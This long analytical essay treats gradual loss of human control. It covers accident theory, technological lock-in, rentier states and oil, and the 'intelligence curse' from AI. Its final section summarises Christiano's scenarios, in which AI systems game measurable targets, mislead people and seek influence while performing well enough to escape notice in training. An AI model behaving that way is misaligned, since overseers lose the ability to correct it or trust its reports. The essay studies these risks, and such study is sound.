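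The researchers found a strong commitment to safety, constant training and several people checking each critical step. They also found that the formal hierarchy ran the ship in routine periods, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with Roberts, described a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land until someone found it. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor for reporting it.

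Weick also had an answer to Perrow's problem of authority. If everyone has learned the same assumptions and priorities, leaders can let people on the spot decide and still expect coordinated action. Such training is expensive, and a ferry company under the cost pressure Rasmussen described may not be able to afford the constant practice that a navy can.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools on American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, even though the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, which should have made this a favourable case for the Berkeley view. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring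 set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Sagan thought Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that military organizations often failed to learn from near misses because an honest account would have embarrassed them. He argued that extra safeguards can backfire. If two inspectors each miss one fault in 100, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault only one time in 10,000. If each relaxes because the other is there, and misses one in 10, together they miss one in 100, the same as one careful inspector. The seven people who reportedly approved Starbucks Korea's "tank" campaign may have relied on one another in this way.

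The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The Berkeley researchers could point out that an alert officer stopped the fighters, and that no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. Sagan thought this looked too much like luck. Neither side predicts an accident rate that the other could check. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records, so their early studies cannot show that organizations with worse records lacked the same habits. The two sides' practical advice is easier to combine, because an organization can train its staff well and also remove connections it doesn't need.

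### Crashes and lasting losses

An accident or financial crash interrupts human control, and people usually notice. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and regulators demanded better training. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks hold more capital. Repairs can be slow or inadequate. NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003 after again getting used to a defect, this time foam breaking off the fuel tank. But NASA still had the authority to ground the fleet, and engineers still knew how to change the shuttles.

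A lasting transfer of influence can happen without a crash. Hammer Co.'s purchasing software never failed, so nobody had reason to investigate it. Perrow's and Rasmussen's theories, and those of bank cascades, explain how a system can stop doing what people want, but mostly assume that the same people will be in charge afterwards. They don't describe a system that works well while people lose the power to choose what it is for. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a later theory about AI, comes closer because it describes many small disruptions weakening society until it can no longer recover.

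In the older work, Bainbridge's example of retired operators comes closest to describing a lasting loss of control. Changes made after an accident can add to this kind of loss. The exchange's pause in trading at 2:45:28 p.m. worked because it was automatic, since nobody could have made the decision in time. Regulators responded to the crash by adding more automatic pauses, which was probably sensible but left people with less to do the next time prices fell.

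## Why established technologies are hard to steer

Stock exchanges could go back to trading at human speed, but this is unlikely because so many firms have built their business around fast computers. Some writers have concluded from cases like this that technology develops by its own logic and people only adapt to it.

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, argued that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, and that the machines' supremacy was "simply a question of time". Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that if people could not do this, it proved their servitude had already begun. This last step makes the claim impossible to refute, because people who keep their machines by choice look the same as people who can no longer give them up.

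### Claims that could be false

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the argument its best-known form in *The Technological Society* (1954). The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* gives his definition of "technique" as all the methods, in every field, that people have arrived at rationally and that are absolutely efficient for their time. In a passage reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), Ellul argued that once one method is clearly the most efficient, nobody really chooses it any more. For example, a surgical operation that has just become possible "is not an object of choice".

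If Ellul's claim is right, a more efficient method should displace its rivals whatever people want. One counterexample is lobotomy, which the Soviet Union banned in 1950, before the drugs that replaced it elsewhere were available. The case also shows that efficiency depends on the goal. Lobotomy was a cheap way to make patients quiet, which served crowded hospitals more than it served patients. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, describes a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's argument but complained that Ellul made technology a "Frankenstein's monster". Critics have since accused AI scenarios of a similar determinism. Ellul's claim is more plausible where anyone who declines a better method loses out to rivals, but in those cases competition drives adoption, as Dafoe argued.

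In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner preferred the term "technological drift" because he did not think technology moved towards any fixed destination. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and these interact in ways that nobody foresaw or chose.

The anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied the Skolt Sámi, a community of reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to their district for fishing trips. Herders soon adopted it because it let them do the yearly roundup in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the new roundups strained pregnant animals. Many families could not afford the machines, sold their stock and gave up herding, and a community of near equals became clearly unequal.

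The herders chose the snowmobile without choosing these results, and ignorance only partly explains why. The early adopters also removed the alternative for everyone else. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only organized groups on snowmobiles could round them up, so a family that wanted to return to skis could hardly do so alone.

Unforeseen results are evidence of drift only if they now accumulate faster than people can correct them, because such results are not new. Winner quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned 2,600 years ago that nobody can tell how an action will end. One reason they might now outpace correction, according to Winner, is that people often learn that a technology has harmed them only after the damage is done, when it is too late to organize against it.

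He also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, some British councils signed long contracts that charged them if they sent too little rubbish to an incinerator, so they had reason to worry that too much recycling would cost them money. This claim is harder to test, because people may also change their goals after discovering something they like. The councils are a fairly clear case, because the pressure to send more rubbish came from the contracts and not from a change in what residents wanted.

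### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes looked for a position between these claims and the view that people can do what they like with technology. He studied the growth of electric power in *Networks of Power* (1983). According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought technology does not drive itself, and that its course depends on social pressures as well as technical possibilities. But a large system gains "technological momentum" as it gathers equipment, debts, trained staff and firms that depend on its continuing much as before. Unlike Ellul's theory, Hughes's predicts that outsiders should have a lot of influence over a young system and less over a mature one.

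Electricity is a good example. Around the time of the First World War, Chicago had one dominant power company, while London had dozens of suppliers and about ten frequencies, largely because its local authorities guarded their independence. In Japan, Tokyo bought early generators from a German company in the 1890s and Osaka bought American ones. Eastern Japan still runs on 50 cycles a second and western Japan on 60. When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, companies in the west could send only about one gigawatt east. Japan has since built more converters but has not unified its frequencies.

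A system can also outlast its purpose. In a 1994 essay, Hughes described a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the American government started building during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. It eventually became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

### How early luck decides

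The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a technology can build up this kind of advantage from almost nothing. He set out his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became famous.

Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer values the preferred technology at 20 and the other at 11. Either technology is worth 2 more for every earlier buyer it has had, because its makers learn from experience and repair shops open. Nobody can wait or switch later.

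At first, all buyers take the technology they prefer. But when A leads by five, someone who prefers B gets 11 + 10 = 21 from A and only 20 from B, leaving aside the bonus that both technologies share. This buyer takes A, and so does everyone afterwards. The order of arrival can therefore decide which technology people buy. With five buyers of each kind, all ten buy the same technology if those who prefer it come first, but each technology gets five buyers if the two kinds alternate.

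Until one side leads by five, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A's chance of winning at any lead is therefore the average of its chances at leads one higher and one lower, so it rises in equal steps, from 0 when B leads by five to 1 when A leads by five. At a lead of x, it is (x + 5)/10. If neither side starts ahead, the market takes 25 buyers on average to settle.

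The last column of the table gives the cost of moving the market to B, assuming a government pays each new buyer just enough to choose B and stops once B leads by five.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins without intervention | Average cost of moving the market to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 18 |
| 3 | 80% | 32 |
| 5 | 100% | 50.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 440.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 10,120.5 |

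From a lead of five onwards, the cost is x(x + 1) + 20.5, so it grows roughly with the square of the lead. At a lead of 100, a subsidy of less than 191 per buyer does not change any buyer's choice. But Arthur warned that a large subsidy could drive out the leading technology when the government only wanted to keep both.

The winner may also be the worse technology, even without bad luck. Suppose all buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and each purchase of A adds 1 to its value for later buyers, while each purchase of B would add 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. The 21st buyer gets a value of 30, but would have got 68 if everyone had bought B.

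All this depends on returns that keep increasing. Buyers in the first example prefer their favourite by 9. If the bonus stopped growing after four buyers, it could never exceed 8, and both technologies would survive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best sites run out, so early luck matters less. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. The model also leaves out owners, who could sell B at a loss until it caught up.

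### Learning too late

In the model, a government can move the market cheaply at the start, but it may have no reason to. The sociologist David Collingridge thought this was usual, and in *The social control of technology* (1980) he called it the "dilemma of control": nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they are apparent, people depend on it. Change is then "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, since groups form that have an interest in keeping the technology.

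Leaded petrol fits only half of this pattern. American health experts warned in 1925 that it could poison the public, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Change was still slow. The United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem isn't a true dilemma. There may well be a middle period when people know enough to act and can still afford to change course. In the example, a harm that becomes visible when A leads by 20 costs 440.5 to undo, and one that becomes visible at a lead of 100 costs 23 times as much. The middle period therefore depends on how fast a technology spreads compared with how fast people discover its effects. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options that would be cheap to correct if they turned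 out to be wrong, rather than rely on better prediction.

### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming, and typists, teachers and employers then got used to the layout. David (1985) made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY had survived despite a better rival, which August Dvorak patented in 1936.

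The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came largely from a 1944 US Navy study of fourteen typists. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, the typists regained their old speed after an average of 52 hours of training and were 74% faster by the end. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak appears to have helped run the Navy study. Liebowitz and Margolis gave more weight to a 1956 government test, in which typists needed about 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's keyboard just to regain their old speed.

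There is also reason to doubt the Navy's figures, which imply that employers ignored an easy profit for decades. If a typist spent 100 hours on training and then worked 74% faster, the employer would recover the lost time in about 135 hours, or less than a month. Employers could have retrained their own typists without waiting for anyone else, so it is more plausible that they had little to gain.

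This weakens the most famous example more than it weakens the theory. Railway gauges are better evidence, because a railway benefits directly when its neighbours use the same gauge. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) found that chance events, reinforced by this kind of feedback, determined the standard gauges in Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia.

But railways also show that people can change an established standard. Over two days in 1886, companies across the American South moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track, so that their trains could run on northern lines. They could do this because the gain was large, the change was small and a few managers could agree on a date. Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that people seldom keep a bad standard for long if somebody could profit by replacing it. Their argument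 doesn't cover cases in which replacement would benefit everyone but nobody can organize it or make money from it.

### Who decides what is better

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker questioned whether a technology can simply be "better". They studied the bicycle, which in the 1870s usually had a very large front wheel. Young athletes liked it because it was fast and daring. It was dangerous for many women and older men, and some people opposed cycling altogether. These groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for, and so about which of its features were faults.

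John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 as a solution to vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly. According to *The Social Construction*, the tyre succeeded because it turned out to make bicycles faster. After 1898 people took the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres for granted, a settlement that Pinch and Bijker call closure.

This is strong evidence against Ellul's "one best way", since riders first had to settle what the bicycle should be best at. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, explain the general view that any design could have turned out differently. That is more than the bicycle case can show, because the air tyre really was faster, whatever any group believed. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions how well the approach deals with conflicts between groups, and Winner complained in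 a 1993 essay that it neglects people who have no say. A study of the snowmobile, for example, could easily miss the families who had to sell their reindeer.

Pinch and Bijker argue that users have the most influence before a design settles, so they largely agree with Hughes and Collingridge about timing. But a settled design can still change. In the 1970s, a few Californians began riding heavy old bicycles down mountains, and manufacturers later sold millions of bicycles based on theirs.

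### Dependence and influence

Steering a technology usually becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, but the cost varies enormously. Railways in the southern United States changed their track gauge within two days, while Japan still has two power grid frequencies because unifying them is considered too expensive. People can also depend on a technology without losing influence over their society. Tokyo residents have no practical way to change the frequency of their power supply, but it doesn't affect their ability to vote, strike or protest.

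The snowmobile was different because it changed how people depended on one another. Herders who had managed with skis and sleds now needed cash, and those without it became wage labourers or left herding.

Hammer Co. is an example of the reverse. Its owner could replace the purchasing software with a competitor's product next month, so the firm isn't locked in to any one technology in Arthur's sense, but it would still have nobody who could buy steel without software. A law that made it easier to change software suppliers would help the owner get a better price, but it would not bring back the two buyers.

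## Why governments and markets serve people at all

While Hammer Co. still employed two steel buyers, the owner had to pay them decently and listen to some of their complaints, because either could leave for a competitor. This gave them influence over the firm without any right to run it. Several social scientists have explained the conduct of states in a similar way, arguing that rulers look after people largely because they need something from them. If so, people could lose influence by becoming less useful, even if they kept every legal right.

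### What rulers need

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly traced the growth of European states to preparation for war. A king who wanted an army needed men, horses, food and money, and most of these belonged to people who did not want to give them up. He could take some by force, but that was expensive and might start a revolt, so he often bargained. In exchange for taxes and soldiers, subjects obtained courts, assemblies and, much later, pensions. In 1629, for example, Charles I of England began to rule without Parliament, living on customs duties and levies of doubtful legality. In 1640 he could not pay for a war against the Scots and had to recall Parliament. By early 1641 it had made him accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years.

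War did not have this effect everywhere. In Tilly's account, rulers of rich trading regions had to bargain with merchants, but Russian tsars had little commerce to tax and instead helped landlords take men and grain from the peasants by force. Tilly also noted that many states founded after 1945 got weapons and money from foreign allies. Their armies could grow strong without any bargain with the population, and many of these armies seized power.

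The political scientist Margaret Levi described a quieter form of bargaining in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). No government can afford an inspector for every taxpayer, so it relies on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay, knowing that the state may punish them if they don't. They tend to continue as long as they believe the government keeps its promises and other people are paying too. They can therefore put pressure on a government without rebelling. Britain introduced a flat-rate local tax, the poll tax, in 1989–90. Millions of people did not pay it, and the government replaced it in 1993.

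Neither account fully explains why rulers would give people votes when they could just lower taxes or hand out bread. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an answer in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). People can rarely organize a revolt, so a ruler who promises benefits during a crisis has little reason to keep the promise afterwards. Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of five, and the ruler promises benefits worth 20 a year. If he provides them only when a revolt is possible, people get an average of 4 a year, and they may prefer to revolt while they can. Votes are a more credible offer because people can still choose the government in years when they can't revolt.

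Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed riots in the countryside and in cities such as Bristol. In a 2015 study, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies close to the rural riots were more likely to elect reformers. But fear of revolt cannot explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand's parliament gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, without a threat of revolution.

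### When a concession pays

The idea behind all three theories can be written as a rule. Let R be the ruler's revenue, d the share of it that depends on citizens, w the share of that part which they can withhold, and c the cost of what they want. The ruler gains by conceding if

R × d × w > c

Suppose a ruler's revenue is 100, 80% of it depends on citizens, and they can withhold 40% of that share. Refusing their demands costs the ruler 32, so a concession that costs 20 is worth making. If only 30% of revenue depends on citizens, refusing costs 12, and the ruler does better to refuse. The ruler breaks even when 50% of revenue depends on citizens.

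The ruler can also use repression to try to reduce how much people withhold. The last column of the table shows the result if repression costs 10 and cuts the share they withhold from 40% to 20%.

| Share of revenue that depends on citizens | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cost of repression, including lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| 60% | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
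| 30% | 12 | 20 | 16 |

If better surveillance lowers the price of repression from 10 to 3, every figure in the last column falls by 7, and repression becomes the cheapest option in every row. At 80%, for example, it costs 19. The ruler still needs the citizens as much as before but no longer grants them the concession. How much people can withhold also depends on how well they organize, because anyone who refuses to pay risks punishment, while everyone shares the benefit.

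A new source of income, such as oil, weakens citizens only if the ruler uses it to cut their taxes, to pay for repression, or to manage without their money until they give in. Suppose instead that citizens go on providing 80, and oil adds 167 to the original 100. Their share of the ruler's income falls to 30%, but the ruler still loses 32 if they refuse to cooperate, so a concession that costs 20 is still worth making.

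### Governments that live on oil

In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added the conditions that the government receives the rents directly and that only a few people work to produce them. Luciani argued that a government with enough of this income can tax its people lightly or not at all, which makes them less likely to demand a say in how it spends the money.

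*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It related each state's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, to its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, allowing for income, religion, earlier score and other differences. In a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of the economy, oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income from it goes to them or to private firms.

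The evidence on how oil has this effect is weaker. States that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, but this accounted for only about 17% of oil's effect, and the link with taxes faded within two or three years. Military spending accounted for about 6%, in a smaller sample. Ross cites John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but hardly any demands for democracy. The effect of oil itself was no longer statistically significant when Ross used a method that compares countries only with their own past.

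In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow countries over time. This helps to rule out older causes, such as a history of weak government, that could explain why a country has both oil and a dictator. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight in which resource income might have harmed democracy. It seemed to have helped in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

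Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so most of the two centuries of data provide little evidence about oil's effect on democracy. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without much oil. Haber and Menaldo had seen oil states become somewhat more democratic and concluded that oil did no harm, but other states had become more democratic much faster.

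This is good evidence for rentier theory, since some of these countries had produced oil for decades, and their politics diverged from other countries' only after governments got most of the money. But Andersen and Ross had no reliable data on when each country nationalized its oil and could not prove that nationalization was the cause. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year assumed for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984.

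Declining oil production offers another test of the theory. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose output had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. The effect came mainly from countries that peaked after 1980, as expected if it depends on how much money the government receives. But the theory doesn't hold everywhere. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through large resource booms, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

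### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample to the idea that governments serve people because they need their taxes, but it still depends on taxing its people. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials and working courts. Its government has since put much of the oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, so Norway doesn't really show what happens when a democracy stops needing its taxpayers.

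Botswana is a harder case for the theory. Mineral exports, mostly diamonds, made up 35% of its economy in Ross's data, the largest share of any country he listed. It was also very poor when it became independent in 1966, so wealth cannot explain why it has held competitive elections ever since. In a 2003 essay, Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson gave much of the credit to older institutions. Tswana chiefs had long consulted public assemblies in which ordinary men could criticize them, and British rule left these institutions largely intact. But one party governed Botswana for 58 years and lost power only in 2024, after a slump in diamond sales. A rentier theorist might have expected the party to lose power after such a slump, although a single election is weak evidence.

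Broader evidence also suggests that earlier institutions matter. Caselli found in *Resource windfalls, political regimes* that windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies but made autocracies more autocratic. Voters who already control a government can presumably keep a share of new wealth even if nobody needs their labour to produce it. But countries with strong institutions often have other advantages, such as higher incomes. In Ross's model, a $10 billion oil discovery lowers a country's democracy score by 0.93 points if its income is $800 a head, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Norway was both rich and democratic, so nobody can separate the effects of income and institutions there.

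Dictators with similar incomes also treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI (Drago and Laine, 2025), quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 in resource rents per person in 1995–2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had fought against a long rebellion in the south in his first years in power. The concession rule should therefore include the risk of losing power as well as the loss of revenue.

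### Useful people are not always free

A ruler who needs people's cooperation may try to train them to cooperate. *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan, 2022) argues that this is why many states took over primary education. Paglayan finds that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars, when elites feared the masses and doubted that repression or concessions alone would keep order. They hoped schools would teach the next generation to obey. In UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, she says politicians thought children would learn good behaviour simply from sitting still, keeping quiet and following a timetable.

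Rulers could even see useful skills as a problem. Econlib's *Obedience School* quotes Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* on Prussia, whose king worried that peasants who learned too much would move to the cities. His advisers proposed a separate curriculum for village schools that would be worthless to anyone seeking a job in town. Most state school systems are older than democracy in their countries, according to Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, so voters cannot have demanded them.

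In the concession rule, this kind of schooling lowers the share that people withhold. If schools cost 5 and reduce that share from 40% to 15%, a ruler who depends on citizens for 80% of revenue loses 17, including the cost of the schools, which is less than the 20 that a concession costs. But the founders' motives don't determine what schools do later. A child taught to read in order to follow the law can also read a banned pamphlet, and democratic governments took over many of these schools and changed what they taught.

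Employers who need workers may also use force. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made surviving workers more valuable. English landowners obtained a law to hold wages down, but wages rose anyway, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, which was also sparsely populated, landlords later tied peasants to the land and made them work more days without pay. Slave-owners in the American South depended almost completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to work, and western European peasants could often move to another lord or a town.

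### How wages turn usefulness into influence

Markets serve people for a similar reason. Firms that need workers pay them wages, which the workers spend on food, housing and entertainment, so other firms can profit by supplying these things. In another chapter, Drago and Laine describe people as both producers and consumers and write that "the market serves them back". A worker who earns 3,000 a month can direct that much production towards her own wants.

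Markets respond much less to people who have needs but no money. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug that cures sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because the patients were poor people in rural Africa. Around 2000, two other companies began selling it in a cream that slows women's facial hair growth. Production for patients resumed in 2001, after pressure from doctors and the World Health Organization, and the drug was at first donated. It was no more useful to patients than before, but it was now making money as a cosmetic, and the pressure had embarrassed the companies.

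Pensioners, landlords, shareholders and people who receive benefits can have purchasing power without being useful to an employer. But they depend on the state or a fund to keep paying them, or on courts to protect their property. A worker whose skills several employers want depends less on any one institution. Most adults below retirement age have little income apart from pay for work, so a general fall in the value of work would leave most of them dependent on payments from the state or a fund.

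### Applying the theory to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people in many countries, as oil did in some. States and companies now pay for schools, roads and good salaries partly because productive people bring in taxes and profits. If AI can do the same work faster and for less money, these investments would no longer bring a return. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and much of the economy could consist of companies trading with one another. Governments would have less reason to pay for schools, even though many parents might still want human teachers for their children.

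Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. If governments come to rely on AI companies as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil, that would be a sign that the curse is taking hold. This measure could mislead, since Norway still looks after its people very well despite relying on oil.

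The table lists the main ways in which AI revenue would resemble oil revenue or differ from it if AI replaced most human work.

| Feature | Oil revenue | AI revenue | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Few | Few | Yes |
| Investment | Very large, so there are few producers | Very large, at least for the most advanced systems | Yes |
| Taxpayers | A few large companies | Probably a few large companies | Yes |
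| First recipient | Mostly governments since the 1970s | Mostly private companies | No |
| Location | Oil fields cannot move | Companies can move data centres and profits | No |
| Effect on the value of other work | Usually limited | Large, because AI does that work | No |
| Soldiers and officials | Still people | Could be software and machines | No |
| Duration | Fields run dry and prices fall | No natural limit | No |

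Some of these differences make the danger to citizens smaller than in an oil state. As long as private companies receive the income from AI, governments may resemble those of oil states in the 1950s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no strong effect of oil on democracy in that period. A government that wants a larger share has to tax firms that may leave for another country. Competition may also keep AI cheap, so that much of the gain would go to its users and leave little rent to tax. But citizens would not necessarily gain power if governments were weaker, because the AI companies could become very powerful.

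Other differences make the danger from AI greater. Oil income can rise without reducing what citizens earn and pay, as in the example where they still provide 80. AI could shrink that 80 by lowering wages. Democracy slowly recovers after an oil peak, but there would be no equivalent recovery if AI kept improving. Drago and Laine therefore expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. They put their hopes in strong institutions and an economy where human work still matters. They don't count on the threat of revolt that may have helped the people of Oman, because they expect AI to detect opponents early and armed drones to defeat them.

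Their prediction that powerful actors simply won't invest in people goes further than the evidence from oil supports. In Ross's study, even a very oil-dependent state lost only about 1.5 points out of 10 on a measure of democracy, and the study didn't measure spending on schools or health. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* also objected that Norway and Congo, two of its main cases, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. But the evidence from oil may understate the danger, because every government in these studies needed people to run and defend the state.

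Iran, which Mahdavy studied in 1970, shows how much this can matter. Its ruler, the Shah, had enormous oil revenues and a large army. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. They were a tiny part of the population, but the state's main income depended on them. Soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared it neutral, which ended the old regime. If the oil wells and the army had run without people, the Shah would have faced neither strikes nor desertions.

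## AI scenarios of slow loss of control before 2025

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an imagined economy that needs no people. Later writers gave their own accounts of how people might slowly lose control to AI. They disagreed about what would cause the loss, how it would end, and whether the AI would have to be misaligned.

### Companies with no people in them

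Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother who drives her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because this is more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could keep building mines and railways for centuries without benefiting anyone.

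In the simplest version, one company makes steel and buys mining robots, and another makes mining robots and buys steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 30 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then provides enough steel for three more, and after ten generations there are 59,049. If it mines enough for only 8 tonnes, the number of robots shrinks unless someone outside the two companies supplies more steel.

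Alexander saw a strong objection to his own idea. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so all demand should lead back to a person. Nobody would pay to set up a loop of companies that serves no person. He therefore thought that people could drop out of the economy only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a customer and each made small errors in serving the next. If each layer passed on 99% of what the customer wanted, only 37% would be left after a hundred layers. But customers stop buying products they dislike, which corrects many such errors.

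He also worried about automated companies that pursue profit without scruples and treat laws as obstacles to get around. But he doubted that the future would look like this, because he expected superintelligent AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory before a whole economy could form around it.

### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could stop serving people who still own the companies and buy the products. Both assume that researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its users want.

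The first part extends Goodhart's and Campbell's observations about targets. People can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trial and error, because votes are easy to count, but they can't use it to find out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue measurable goals and how well they can pursue all others. Police forces, for example, might reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

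In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice these problems for a while and choose better measures. But as the systems become too complex to understand, people need AI for this job too, and they train it on results they can measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, most people are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

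The most doubtful step is the claim that people will eventually be unable to correct their measures. The patients who lost their sight in Bristol knew it regardless of the hospital's rating, and AI could help inspectors find such cases. Harms that take decades to appear, or that victims don't recognize, fit the scenario better.

### Systems that seek influence

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training keeps the systems that do well on a task, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to do well, because people give more work and trust to systems that perform. Training may therefore fail to distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. This is a selection argument, like the one Hendrycks made in 2023. Christiano didn't know how often such systems would appear. Such systems are more likely because many different goals give a system a reason to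 seek influence. But developers improve systems gradually, and might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to use this strategy.

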